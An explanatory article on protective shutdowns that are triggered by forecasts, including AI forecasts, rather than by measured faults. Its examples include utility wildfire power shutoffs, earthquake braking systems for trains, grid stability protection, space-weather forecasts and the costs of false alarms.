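# Protective shutdowns triggered by AI forecasts rather than by measured faults

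## What a protective shutdown is and what can trigger it

In a protective shutdown, an operator stops a machine or interrupts a service to prevent a greater harm. Power grids, railways, pipelines and chemical plants have long had systems for this, most of which act only after an instrument detects a fault. Forecasts, many of which now come from machine-learning models, let operators shut down earlier, while the equipment is still sound. Some of these shutdowns will be unnecessary, and often nobody can tell which ones were.

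Two cases from Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, show the difference between responding to a fault and acting on a forecast. On 4 June 2024, at about 1:17 p.m., a tree near Scotts Creek in Lake County hit a power line. *New technology leads to quicker power cutoff time for hazards* (Larson, 2024) reported that PG&E had switched on settings there that turn the power off within a tenth of a second. In July 2026, PG&E cut power because of what the wind might do to its lines. Its weather models detected an unusual pattern of dry northwest wind on 13 July, and it began notifying customers on 14 July and cut power to 5,186 of them on 15 July, according to PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026). The crews who patrolled the lines afterwards found no damage or hazards.

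Utilities call a power cut like the one in July a public safety power shutoff (PSPS). California's regulator first approved the practice in 2012, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) counts 92 utilities with written procedures for it. An instrument can detect a tree on a wire, but the chance that a tree will fall tomorrow is an estimate, which affects how an operator can justify, test and defend a shutdown.

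### How a protective system works

Protective shutdown systems have much the same parts in every industry. NIST's *Safety Instrumented System*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists sensors, logic solvers and final control elements, which together take a process to a safe state when it violates conditions that engineers set in advance. On a power line, the sensors measure voltage and current, and a protective relay supplies the logic. When the readings match a fault, such as a short circuit to the ground, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open and disconnect the line. The automatic act that starts the shutdown, here the opening of the breaker, is called the trip. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), a primer from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, also counts the communication links, the substation's direct-current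 supply and the wiring to the breaker as parts of the system. If any of these fails, the fault may stay on the line even if the relay works.

The safe state is the condition that does least harm, and it need not be "off". Automatic responses to warnings from ShakeAlert, the US West Coast's earthquake warning system, include lifts that stop at the nearest floor and open their doors, and pipeline valves that open in some cases and close in others (Congressional Research Service, *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System*, 2025). Cal OES (2022), California's emergency services office, describes a commuter railway that can instruct its trains to stop just outside tunnels and bridges. Stopping inside a tunnel would be less safe in an earthquake.

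Such a system can fail in two ways. It can miss a trip, by failing to trip or tripping too late when the harm is real, or make a false trip when the harm would not have come. Protection engineers call freedom from missed trips dependability and freedom from false trips security. The engineering standard that NERC quotes defines dependability as the "degree of certainty that a relay or relay system will operate correctly". Security is the degree of certainty that it will not operate incorrectly, and does not refer to cybersecurity here. A relay that trips more slowly than its design requires has failed in dependability, while one that trips too fast has failed in security, since it may open ahead of the breaker that should have dealt with the fault. A more sensitive setting improves dependability but reduces security, because it picks up both fainter faults and more harmless disturbances.

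Both failures occur regularly even when an instrument measures the line. For the western grid, the *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) from WECC, the regional reliability body, reports 53 misoperations against 1,223 protection system operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Six of the 53 were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault. WECC treats these as more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system longer and more distant equipment has to clear it. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common category in NERC's data.

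Engineers have been able to reduce these numbers. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) covers another region of the North American grid, where misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. Its reviewers attributed 39% of the cases from 2020 to 2024 to human errors such as wrong settings and 44% to components, and classed the other 17% as "unknown" or "other". They could identify causes because a relay trip leaves readings that usually let them establish whether there was a fault and what the relay should have done. When an operator shuts something down because of a forecast, there are no readings to show what would have happened without the shutdown.

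### Four kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in how much the operator knows at the moment of the trip.

A *measured-fault trip* starts only when an instrument registers that something has already failed or left its limits. A household circuit breaker, for example, opens because too much current is flowing through it, regardless of what anyone predicted. A measured fault is the most certain basis for a shutdown, but it does not prove that the fault would have caused harm. An animal that touches a power line in wet grass will trip the breaker, though it probably would not have started a fire. The cause can also remain unknown, and PG&E's customer page *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* says that patrols sometimes cannot find what set off an outage.

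A *precursor trip* starts on a measured event that is not yet the harm but almost always leads to it. Earthquakes are the usual example. Nobody can predict one, but once it has begun, the fast primary waves (P-waves) reach the nearest sensors before the slower, more damaging secondary waves (S-waves) reach places further away. People further from the origin may therefore get more warning, according to the US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview*. The railway company JR East (2012) has seismographs along the coast and along its high-speed lines, and can stop its trains as soon as they detect P-waves. In the earthquake of March 2011, a seismograph on the Miyagi coast detected the S-wave and triggered a power cut along about 170 km of the Tohoku Shinkansen, where two trains were running at about 270 km/h. Their emergency brakes came on about ten seconds before the tremors arrived,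 according to the Government of Japan (2013). The precursor in this case was the damaging shaking itself, measured at the coast before it reached the trains.

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near the California-Nevada border that had not happened. People hundreds of miles away received it, and the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) wrote to the Geological Survey to ask about it. The Congressional Research Service counts 41 public alerts between October 2019 and September 2023, and 12 earthquakes that the system missed because it misjudged their location or underestimated their size. The 41 alerts were for earthquakes that caused light shaking and little damage. A correct alert was therefore a much better guide to shaking than to serious harm, and if a railway had made a full stop for every alert, most of those stops would have been unnecessary.

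A *forecast trip* is a shutdown that starts because a model estimates that a failure is likely, when no instrument has yet measured a fault. PG&E's shutoff of July 2026 was a forecast trip, although the staff who decided on it also had real-time reports from the company's hazard centre. Those reports described conditions rather than faults, and dangerous conditions usually pass without any particular line starting a fire. Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, found that a PG&E circuit with at least a mile in a high fire-threat district causes an ignition about once every three years.

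A forecast is less certain than a precursor, and it is also harder to check afterwards. After an earthquake alert, the shaking either comes or it doesn't, so everyone soon knows whether the alert was right. After a forecast trip, the line carries no current and cannot start a fire, so the absence of a fire doesn't show whether the forecast was right. Patrols can partly check by looking for branches on the wires. PG&E found nothing in July 2026; after a shutoff in 2019, inspections found 550 instances of wind damage that could have started fires, according to Energy Central's *Rising Fire Risk Prompts Utilities to Deliberately Cut Power*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. But patrols can't establish whether the damage would have started a fire, and they may find little trace of a branch that brushed the wire and blew away.

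In *forecast arming*, the operator uses the forecast only to make measured-fault protection more sensitive, and a real fault still has to occur before the service stops. San Diego Gas & Electric has worked this way since about 2010. When it expects extreme fire weather, it remotely switches breakers and similar devices to a more sensitive profile, according to *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, a page from the California regulator, CPUC. Portland General Electric's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* describes the same idea for customers in Oregon, where the devices on the line work in three ways depending on the fire risk. A wrong forecast does little harm by itself, because nobody loses power unless something disturbs the line. However, customers have sudden outages more often, and the utility cannot warn them of these as it can of a planned shutoff.

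### Where AI comes in

None of these triggers requires AI, and a trip that involves AI is not necessarily based on a forecast. *AI Could Snuff Out Wildfires One Power Line at a Time* (Bersine, 2025) describes neural networks that researchers at NREL, a US energy laboratory, trained to recognise high-impedance faults. In such a fault, a fallen wire touches the ground but releases so little energy that ordinary equipment often misses it, though it can still throw sparks. The networks detect faults that already exist, so they support measured-fault protection. The utility uses their output to decide where to send people, and the networks do not open breakers.

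"AI that shuts down a power line" can mean at least three different arrangements. In the most modest, which PG&E uses, AI only makes the forecasts. *PG&E uses artificial intelligence to weigh elevated fire risk* (Local News Matters, 2026) quotes the company's chief meteorologist on a machine-learning model that improves its weather predictions. Other models estimate how likely the weather is to cause an outage and how likely that outage is to start a fire. The company compares the results with thresholds, looks at outside forecasts and then decides. A person making that decision can catch an absurd number, but it is less clear that they can catch a wrong number that looks plausible.

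AI can also make the decision in place of the relay, with its output wired to the breaker. In *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* (2026), Idaho National Laboratory expects fault-detection models to remain passive tools for the first few years of adoption, while the existing protection operates independently ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the laboratory's term for AI). The laboratory knows of no regulation that explicitly bars AI from power grids, but it says autonomous tripping would require significantly more evidence and testing. For planned shutoffs, Khan, Mohsenian-Rad and Parvania trained a classifier on utilities' reports to reproduce the utilities' decisions from forecasts. They built it to make those decisions easier to understand, but the same kind of program could in principle make them.

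The most ambitious arrangement gives a general agent access to switches. Such an agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that receives a goal in ordinary words and works out its own steps using whatever software it can reach. A forecasting model that only decides whether to trip has fixed inputs and one output, so engineers can run years of old data through it and count the errors. An agent might open a breaker, reroute power, change a setting or do something that nobody had listed. NERC distinguishes protection, which disconnects equipment to isolate faults or prevent damage, from control, which mainly keeps voltages and loads within limits, and an agent would do both. Good results for a forecasting model are therefore very weak evidence that an agent should have access to the switches.

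### Two questions

People arguing about these systems often conflate the question of whether a forecast is enough reason for a shutdown with the question of whether a machine may act on a forecast without human involvement.

Metrolink, the commuter railway in Southern California, shows that the response to a warning can be automated without changing the warning's source. In September 2021 it connected the earthquake warning system ShakeAlert to Positive Train Control, which prevents collisions and derailments, to send messages to train crews. According to Cal OES, the crews had to slow the train themselves. Metrolink installed a new version on the same line in May 2022, and in June Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the railway was testing technology to slow or stop trains automatically. PG&E, by contrast, accepts a forecast as sufficient grounds for a shutdown, but people still give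 the order. Someone who objects to shutdowns triggered by forecasts can therefore still accept automatic braking on an earthquake warning, and someone who wants a person in the control room may have no objection to forecasts.

The arguments for shutting down on a forecast are mostly about time. A trip triggered by a measured fault cannot begin until the tree is on the wire, and by then there may be a spark. Warner and colleagues estimate that the more sensitive breaker settings cut a circuit's chance of starting a fire on a high-risk day by 82%. For a line without power, they assume, plausibly, that contact with vegetation starts no fires. Idaho National Laboratory observes that human review limits the speed advantage a model offers, but how much this matters depends on how much warning there is. Ten seconds before earthquake tremors is too little time for discussion. PG&E had two days between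 the first sign of trouble and the power cut, so the argument for leaving people out is weak in that case.

Forecasts can also cause false trips, and customers may struggle to get an explanation for them. The 2019 shutoff affected about a million customers, and PG&E was fined more than $100 million for the disorder, even though its inspectors had found wind damage. Because harm on any one line is rare, even a good model will order many unnecessary shutdowns. California requires the utility to report the factors behind each circuit it cut, and a company officer verifies the report. Khan and colleagues complain that shutoff decisions made by people already often lack transparency and consistency, and a defender of automation could fairly reply that a fixed rule would at least be consistent. Still, a customer who has lost power can demand that the company's officers explain their judgment. If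 the model had tripped the line by itself, the company could produce a probability and a threshold, but it would still have to explain who had decided that these were enough to justify the shutdown.

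## How much time there is between warning and harm

A protective shutdown takes time to work. If the operator has not finished it when the harm begins, it prevents only part of the harm, or none. The condition for a complete shutdown is a simple budget:

sensing + deciding + actuating + reaching the safe state < time from trigger to harm

Sensing lasts until the instruments have collected enough data to act on. Deciding covers the computation and any human approval, and actuating runs from the command to the moment the breaker opens or the brakes grip. The time needed to reach a safe state after that varies most between industries. A power line is nearly safe as soon as the current stops, while a fast train needs more than a minute to brake.

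A forecast can trigger a shutdown earlier, but it doesn't make the shutdown itself any faster. Its value therefore depends on whether a shutdown triggered by a measured fault would have come in time. A household circuit breaker normally opens before the wiring overheats, so forecasting overloads would add little except needless blackouts. When a tree touches a power line, even a fast shutdown may come after the first spark, so waiting for the fault means accepting some risk of fire. Many cases fall between these two, because a partly completed shutdown can still prevent much of the harm.

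### What twenty seconds are worth to a train

European rules for rolling stock require a high-speed train to stop from 300 km/h within 3,650 m in normal emergency braking (EUR-Lex, 2025). A train that just meets this limit decelerates at about 0.95 m/s² on average (the square of the speed divided by twice the distance) and takes about 88 seconds to stop. No earthquake warning in Japan or California reliably comes that far ahead of the shaking. The table shows how much a train braking at that rate has slowed by the time the shaking arrives.

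| Braking time before the shaking | Speed when it arrives | Kinetic energy removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 283 km/h | 11% |
| 10 seconds | 266 km/h | 22% |
| 20 seconds | 232 km/h | 40% |
| 40 seconds | 163 km/h | 70% |
| 60 seconds | 95 km/h | 90% |

Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the first seconds of braking remove the most energy. Assuming constant braking, twenty seconds of it cuts a train's speed by less than a quarter but its energy by two fifths. Energy is only a rough guide to danger, since a derailment also depends on how the track moves and what stands beside it, but this early loss of energy is why railways spend money to save a single second.

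A 20-second warning also gives less than 20 seconds of braking. In the earthquake of March 2011, about three seconds passed between the power cut and the emergency brakes, according to the Government of Japan's *LESSONS FROM DISASTERS*. With the same delay, the train in the example would brake for 17 seconds and still be moving at about 242 km/h. JR East (2005) planned to add 28 seismometer sites to the 47 along its lines, which would shorten detection by one second at best, and was studying how to cut the time for brake control from two seconds to one.

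### How an earthquake stops a Japanese train

Japan's first system for stopping high-speed trains before the shaking arrived used remote seismographs, which signalled the power supply when the ground moved more than a set amount. Nipponia's *Earthquake warning* (2005) explains that this method relied on the main shock waves. Detecting the P-wave, which is weaker but travels faster, could give more warning time.

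*Improving the Earthquake Early Warning System and Operation Control after Earthquake* (Keyaki and Ono, 2025) describes how JR East now uses the time between warning and harm. From the first second of the P-wave, the system estimates the earthquake's magnitude and the distance and direction of its epicentre. It then calculates where damage is likely and cuts the power to the trains there, which makes them brake. If the ground motion grows, the system revises its estimate and can extend the area. Alarms based on the S-wave also run as a second layer.

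The magnitude comes from a formula that researchers fitted to past earthquakes:

M = P₁ log D + P₂ log Δ + P₃ + P₄Δ

Here D is the largest vertical displacement so far and Δ is the distance to the epicentre. The terms with P₂ and P₄ correct for the waves weakening as they spread out and as the ground absorbs them. JR East used to keep P₃ constant, which could make the first estimates too low because even a large earthquake may have moved the ground very little after one second. The railway now changes P₃ every second.

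Keyaki and Ono tested the change on records of 4,429 earthquakes from 2020 to 2022. There were 60 alarms under the old formula in those three years, and the new one added 12. In the 13 earthquakes where a P-wave alarm had cut the power, the average time from detecting the wave to cutting the power fell from 3.9 seconds to 1.3. JR East put the new values into service in February 2024.

Nordot, a Japanese news platform, reported that those 2.6 seconds shorten the stop from 320 km/h by about 230 m. A train at full speed covers that distance in 2.6 seconds. At the braking rate in the table, the train would also be about 9 km/h slower when the shaking arrived. Acting sooner adds about four emergency stops a year to the existing total of roughly 20. The trigger is a measured wave, but the decision to stop also involves a small forecast, and JR East accepts the extra stops to act on that forecast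 sooner.

Sensors closer to the source can give more warning time without making the formula more sensitive. The Japan Times (2017) reported that data from the Pacific seafloor would trigger emergency stop signals 10 to 30 seconds earlier on some JR East lines. According to Scientific American, seafloor instruments picked up a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in 2018 20 seconds before the nearest seismometer on land. JR West's *山陽新幹線早期地震検知警報システムに活用する海底地震計情報の追加について* (2026) announced that the Sanyo Shinkansen would use another seafloor network from 1 April 2026. The company expects to detect earthquakes between Shikoku and the Hyuga Sea up to about 20 seconds earlier. These gains apply to earthquakes out at sea, and the larger figures are best cases.

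In an inland earthquake, there may be too little time to start braking before the S-wave arrives, however good the equipment is. At typical speeds of 6 km/s for the P-wave and 3.5 km/s for the S-wave, the S-wave falls one second further behind for every 8.4 km from the source. JR East's 1.3 seconds of processing and the three seconds before the brakes came on in 2011 add up to 4.3 seconds. By this rough estimate, a train that relied on a trackside sensor and was within about 36 km of the source would not have begun to brake when the S-wave arrived. In October 2004, an earthquake in the inland Chuetsu region derailed a Joetsu Shinkansen train, the first such derailment since the service opened in 1964.

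The best-documented success came in the earthquake of March 2011, when a coastal seismograph triggered the brakes on two trains about ten seconds before the first tremors. At the European braking rate, ten seconds would have slowed them from about 270 km/h to 236 km/h. The Mineta Transportation Institute, a transport research centre in California, credits the system with slowing trains from 275 km/h to 70 km/h (171 to 43.5 mph). Slowing that much takes about a minute, so most of the braking must have happened after the first tremors.

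The coastal seismograph detected the earthquake about 24 seconds before the first stop signal went out, because ground acceleration first had to pass a threshold. An immediate alarm could have more than tripled the braking time before the tremors arrived.

The institute also writes that no trains derailed and no passengers or crew died. However, the Japan Transport Safety Board (2013) investigated an accident involving a test train that was entering Sendai station at about 72 km/h. That train had no lead time, because its driver felt the strong shaking and saw the stop signal at the same moment, and only then applied the emergency brake.

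### ShakeAlert in California

In the American system, sensors across the state send P-wave data to a processing centre, which estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and sends an alert to users. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit railway, runs its own server to process these alerts. If the server calculates an intensity above IV on the Modified Mercalli scale, which measures shaking rather than the size of the earthquake, it signals the trains to slow to about 27 mph. Trains normally run at up to 70 mph, and slowing from that speed to 27 mph reduces a train's kinetic energy by about 85%. If the earthquake was large, train operators wait for permission to move or drive slowly to the next station while staff inspect the track. Pipeline operators can connect the same kind of alert to a valve, and the time needed to reach a safe state then depends on the valve and on what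 is already in the pipe.

BART tests its automatic earthquake stop every quarter, while trains are carrying passengers. Its success in real earthquakes has been modest so far. It worked in the magnitude 6.0 Napa earthquake of 2014, but no trains were running at the time, about 3:20 a.m.

Detecting an earthquake and deciding to issue an alert can use up most of the warning time near the epicentre. On 9 December 2024, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck about 63 km east of Carson City, Nevada. The first alert went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began and gave the correct magnitude (ShakeAlert, 2024). At 3.5 km/s, the S-wave would have travelled about 57 km by then, leaving Carson City under two seconds, minus the time needed to deliver the alert to a phone. San Francisco, about 330 km from the epicentre, would have had nearly 80 seconds, though the shaking there would have been much weaker.

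### What the false alerts set in motion

Early estimates rest on few stations and a few seconds of data, and they can go badly wrong.

On 5 January 2018 the Japan Meteorological Agency warned of strong shaking from a magnitude 6.4 earthquake off Ibaraki, near Tokyo. The alert set off alarms on millions of phones in and around the capital. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the prediction system had processed a magnitude 4.4 earthquake off Ibaraki and an almost simultaneous magnitude 3.9 earthquake in Toyama as one event. The two were about 350 km apart, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Two minor quakes ‘wrongly trigger’ Japan’s alert system* (2018). The agency issues these alerts when it predicts shaking of at least "lower 5" on the Japanese intensity scale, but both earthquakes reached only 3.

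Two other mistaken earthquake alerts in Japan stopped trains. In August 2013, railways halted their high-speed lines as soon as an alert arrived, but the only earthquake was a magnitude 2.3 in Wakayama at 4:56 p.m. All trains were running again by 5:15, according to *The Quake That Wasn't*, which also cites a report that electrical noise may have disturbed a sensor. In July 2020, the system misplaced a magnitude 5.8 earthquake by about 450 km and so calculated its magnitude as 7.3. BloombergQuint's *‘Overstated Magnitude’ Caused Quake Alert That Set Tokyo on Edge* reported that the warning covered areas with about half of Japan's population and halted trains and subway lines in Tokyo.

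USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces ShakeAlert's false alert of December 2025 to five seismometers. Faulty communications produced false readings at three of them, a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The processing software classified the five signals together as a magnitude 5.9 earthquake. Safeguards against such signals did not stop the alert, which went out through the federal wireless alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. The USGS account does not mention trains or valves. According to Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, people received phone instructions to drop and hold on to something sturdy, and the agency took the earthquake off its website moments later.

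Waiting for more stations, or for a few more seconds of data from each, would probably have exposed some of these errors, but it would also have delayed every correct alert. USGS says it is changing how its software handles false triggers while still requiring extremely rapid detection, which limits how much checking it can add. For a railway, the case for accepting the errors is fairly good. The 2013 stop lasted about twenty minutes, and a train that brakes only after an earthquake is confirmed may still be at full speed when the S-wave arrives.

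### Splitting a grid 200 milliseconds ahead

The generators on a power grid turn in step. A serious fault on a main transmission line can keep some of them from delivering their power, which makes their rotors speed up. The phase difference between these generators and the rest, or how far ahead they are in each turn, then grows. Beyond a certain point, the two groups can't pull each other back into step. Engineers call this loss of synchronism, or step-out, and it can bring down the whole system.

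*A predictive out-of-step protection system based on observation of the phase difference* (Ohura, Suzuki and colleagues, 1990) describes a Tokyo Electric Power scheme that acts before the grid becomes unstable. The scheme samples the voltage at substations near the large generators 600 times a second and uses the measurements to predict the phase difference 200 milliseconds ahead. If the prediction exceeds the threshold for instability, the scheme splits the grid, taking into account how supply and demand will balance afterwards. Some customers may still lose power, but the operator avoids a total collapse.

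Here a fault has already happened and the scheme forecasts its consequences, so it is closer to a precursor trip than to cutting power on a weather forecast. The prediction is also easier than judging how large an earthquake will become from the first second of its P-wave, which holds only indirect evidence of the final size. Heavy rotors cannot change speed abruptly, and 200 milliseconds contain 120 new samples.

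A related system was acting automatically on predictions on a major grid long before the current interest in AI. When a severe fault struck the company's grid on 22 May 1992, the system predicted the instability and disconnected the fewest generators needed to restore stability, according to *Stabilizing control, system preventing loss of synchronism from extension* (Matsuzawa, Yanagihashi and colleagues, 1995). The loss of synchronism did not spread to the other generators. This is one event, described largely by the company's own engineers, and it doesn't show how often the system disconnects generators needlessly. The company kept using the approach, and *Boso area step out prevention relay system* (National Museum of Nature and Science, 2021) lists a later installation in Chiba that has operated since 2007.

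### Half an hour before a solar storm

Geomagnetic storms allow much more time. When a cloud of solar plasma disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, the changing field drives currents through long conductors such as transmission lines. *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (2026), a review, explains that these currents can saturate transformers, raise the demand for reactive power (which grids need to hold their voltage), make the voltage unstable and, in extreme cases, contribute to transformer damage. In March 1989 such currents blacked out Quebec's entire grid in less than two minutes, according to HotHardware's *NASA's AI DAGGER Model Would Give You 30 Minutes To Prepare*. Automatic relays can act that quickly, but operators can hardly rearrange a grid in that time.

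Machine-learning models move the trigger earlier, to conditions in the solar wind. NASA describes a model called DAGGER that predicts magnetic disturbances around the world 30 minutes ahead. It makes each prediction in less than a second and updates every minute, and its developers compared its predictions with measurements from storms in 2011 and 2015. CU Boulder's *Forecasters can now predict space weather-induced disruptions to the power grid* (2024) describes a forecast that gives transmission operators about an hour's notice. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) announces a system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives, where damage is likely.

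These figures are so similar because many forecasts depend on spacecraft at L1, a point about 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun. Solar wind covers that distance in about 63 minutes at 400 km/s and about 31 minutes at 800 km/s. A cloud at 1,500 km/s would take about 17 minutes, and the fastest clouds are often among the most dangerous. *Cosmic-Ray-Constrained LSTM Model for Geomagnetic Storm Prediction* (2025) calls this a fundamental ceiling for models that use only these monitors, and proposes adding cosmic-ray data. A better model using the same measurements can make the warning more accurate, but the spacecraft still can't detect the cloud any sooner.

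The heliosphere review reports that deep-learning models predict the largest magnetic disturbances better than simple baselines do. It also finds that the field changes fastest during substorm expansions, which are sudden releases of energy in the Earth's magnetic surroundings, and that their fine structure is chaotic. The currents induced in the grid are therefore hardest to predict when they are most dangerous. An operator may know that a dangerous hour is coming but not which transformer is at risk, or in which minute.

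That is a weak basis for disconnecting a city, but a reasonable one for milder steps such as bringing in reserves or reducing the load on exposed lines. Grid operators prepare for such storms. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) cites a study of the measures used on New Zealand's network during the storm of May 2024.

### Where there is time for a person

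The budget also shows how long a person has to decide, which is the time from trigger to harm minus the time needed for sensing, actuating and reaching the safe state. If a train needs 88 seconds to stop and the warning comes 20 seconds before the shaking, the result is negative. Each second spent deciding delays braking, so the train is moving faster when the shaking arrives.

Even a short human check can use up much of the warning time. When a passenger pulls the alarm on a European train between stations, the brakes come on automatically after about ten seconds unless the driver acknowledges the alarm. That delay is sensible for a passenger alarm because it lets the driver avoid stopping in a bad place, such as a tunnel. If a railway applied the same delay to a 20-second earthquake warning, the train would still be travelling at about 266 km/h when the ground moved, instead of 232 km/h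 with immediate braking.

| Lead time | Case | Room for a person before the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | Predicted loss of synchronism | None; people can only set the threshold in advance |
| Seconds to tens of seconds | Earthquake warning for a fast train | None without losing braking time; people decide when to restart |
| About 30 to 60 minutes | Geomagnetic storm forecast | Enough to approve a prepared measure, hardly enough to invent one |
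| One to several days | Wind forecast for power lines | Enough to question the forecast, warn customers and call off the shutdown |

In the middle of this range, how much people can use their own judgment depends on how well they have prepared. If a storm forecast arrives 30 minutes ahead and the operators need 20 minutes to rearrange the grid, they have 10 minutes to decide. Agreeing on the measures beforehand lets them use that time well, but they will probably waste it if they first have to find out who is in charge. When the danger is wind, operators can wait for another forecast and still have time to cancel the shutdown.

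## What a needless shutdown costs

A needless shutdown causes all the usual harm of a shutdown without preventing any. Operators often cannot tell whether a shutdown triggered by a forecast was needed, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary power cuts, which do similar damage. Customers who hear of a cut two days ahead can charge batteries and move food, so figures from sudden blackouts probably overstate the damage from an announced shutdown.

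| Cost | Usual measure | What the measure tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lost service | Energy not supplied, times a value per unit | Differences between customers |
| Harm to health | Deaths and hospital admissions, compared with similar days | Harm that never reaches a hospital |
| Loss of water and telephones | Customers cut off, and for how long | Emergency calls that nobody could make |
| Stopping and restarting | Repairs, earlier maintenance, accidents | Wear that appears years later |
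| Lost trust | Surveys, and responses to later warnings | People who quietly switch a system off |

### The price of lost electricity

Economists price an outage with the value of lost load, which is what customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of electricity, or what they would accept as compensation. It is usually stated per megawatt-hour, which a home drawing one kilowatt on average uses in about six weeks. Some economists estimate it by dividing a region's economic output by the electricity it consumes, while others survey customers. Survey results depend heavily on the wording, because people usually demand more to accept a power cut than they would pay to avoid one.

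Estimates of the value of lost load vary widely. *The Value of Lost Load (VoLL) for Electricity in Great Britain* (London Economics, 2013) puts it at £16,940 per MWh for households and small businesses at peak time on a winter weekday. The Brattle Group's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) gives $35,685 per MWh for most of Texas. MISO, which runs the neighbouring grid across much of the central United States, raised the value it uses to price shortages from $3,500 to $10,000 per MWh in 2025.

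Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest power company, cut power at 10 a.m. on 17 December 2025, before an expected windstorm arrived. The shutoff affected nearly 50,000 people in Boulder, Clear Creek and other counties, according to CPR News' *More than 100,000 Xcel customers still without power Wednesday night* (2025). If 50,000 customers each lost one kilowatt for 24 hours, the total would be 1,200 MWh, worth $12 million at MISO's value and $43 million at the Texas value. The true cost may be higher, because the outage lasted several days, according to Mulligan, in *The power grid is breaking. Can it fix itself?*. The estimate is also crude because it treats every hour without power as equally costly. A restaurant can lose a whole evening's income in the first minute, while a patient with a battery-powered medical device may not be affected until the battery runs out in the tenth hour.

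The wind would have cut off some of these customers anyway. Xcel Energy's *Restoration work begins following Public Safety Power Shutoff, weather-related outages* (2025) reported about 50,000 outages from the shutoff that evening and another 68,500 from the weather. The shutoff therefore caused only the extra time that people spent without power, which nobody can measure directly. The number of people affected is also uncertain. CPR News' *Xcel Energy considers power shutoffs Friday for Northern Colorado* (2026) later gave a figure of about 115,000 customers for the shutoffs of 17 to 19 December, which may include a second shutoff that Xcel had planned for the 19th or some of the storm outages.

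### Health, water and telephones

The best-known study of deaths in a power cut, *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012), compared deaths during New York City's two-day blackout in August 2003 with the number expected for the season, weather and other conditions. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, about 90 extra deaths in all. Deaths did not dip afterwards, as they would have if the blackout had only hastened deaths that were days away. *Health Impact in New York City During the Northeastern Blackout of 2003* (Lin and colleagues, 2011) found a sharp rise in hospital admissions for respiratory illness, but no such rise for heart or kidney disease.

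These studies cover one sudden blackout of a very large city in hot weather, so their percentages don't apply to a small shutoff with two days' notice. But they show that a power cut can kill people without anyone recording it as the cause. An operator who counts only deaths doctors attribute to an outage will probably count too few.

People who use medical equipment at home face the most obvious danger. In November 2025 the newsroom Type Investigations and the magazine High Country News published an analysis of outages caused by PG&E's sensitive "fast-trip" breaker settings. PG&E has 233,590 customers who rely on electricity for medical devices or life support. More than 48,000 people with medical needs went through fast-trip outages in 2024. One woman in the report is in her 80s and has lung disease and heart failure. Her free backup battery is too small to run her oxygen machine, so in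 an outage she has to connect herself to compressed oxygen tanks that last eight hours each.

Homes with their own wells can lose running water too, because the pump needs electricity. Type Investigations found that thousands of the customers cut off in 2024 use well water. It also found that more people along rural circuits lack internet or telephone service at home, which makes it harder for them to call for help.

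### The cost of stopping and restarting

Restoring power takes longer than cutting it. Crews have to check that a line is safe before they energise it, and after the December storm Xcel expected repairs and restoration to take several hours to several days. In a power plant, a sudden stop also strains hot metal by cooling it quickly. Gas turbine operators therefore count a trip from full load as several ordinary starts, which brings the next overhaul closer.

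Restarting a plant can be more dangerous than running it. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people while workers were restarting a unit. The unit had been shut down for planned maintenance, but every needless shutdown at such a plant adds another restart.

Customers take risks when they improvise backup power. Jerry Baker runs a summer camp in the Sierra foothills for adults and children with disabilities. One night in July 2023, his exhausted staff had to move a heavy generator with a tractor and switch small ones between refrigerators and air conditioners. He told Type Investigations that he realised somebody might get seriously hurt. The next morning he rented a generator for about $800 a week. He kept it for six weeks but left it off about three quarters of the time, so the frequent outages cost him money even on days when the power stayed on.

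### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Many people assume that false alarms teach the public to ignore real ones. Researchers have often studied this using American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes caused more casualties in areas with higher false-alarm rates. They analysed tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. They estimated that a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

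A decade later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *"Cry Wolf" Effect?*, found little sign of this effect. They surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and compared the answers with each county's record of warnings. People's beliefs about the false-alarm rate bore no relation to the real rate, and the real rate did not predict whether they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to say they took shelter. Surveys can overstate what people do, and casualty counts are harder to dispute. But false alarms seem unlikely to wear down public trust if most people don't know how many there have been.

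Professionals see far more alarms and know better how often they are right. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 automatic warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these controllers ignored real warnings or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

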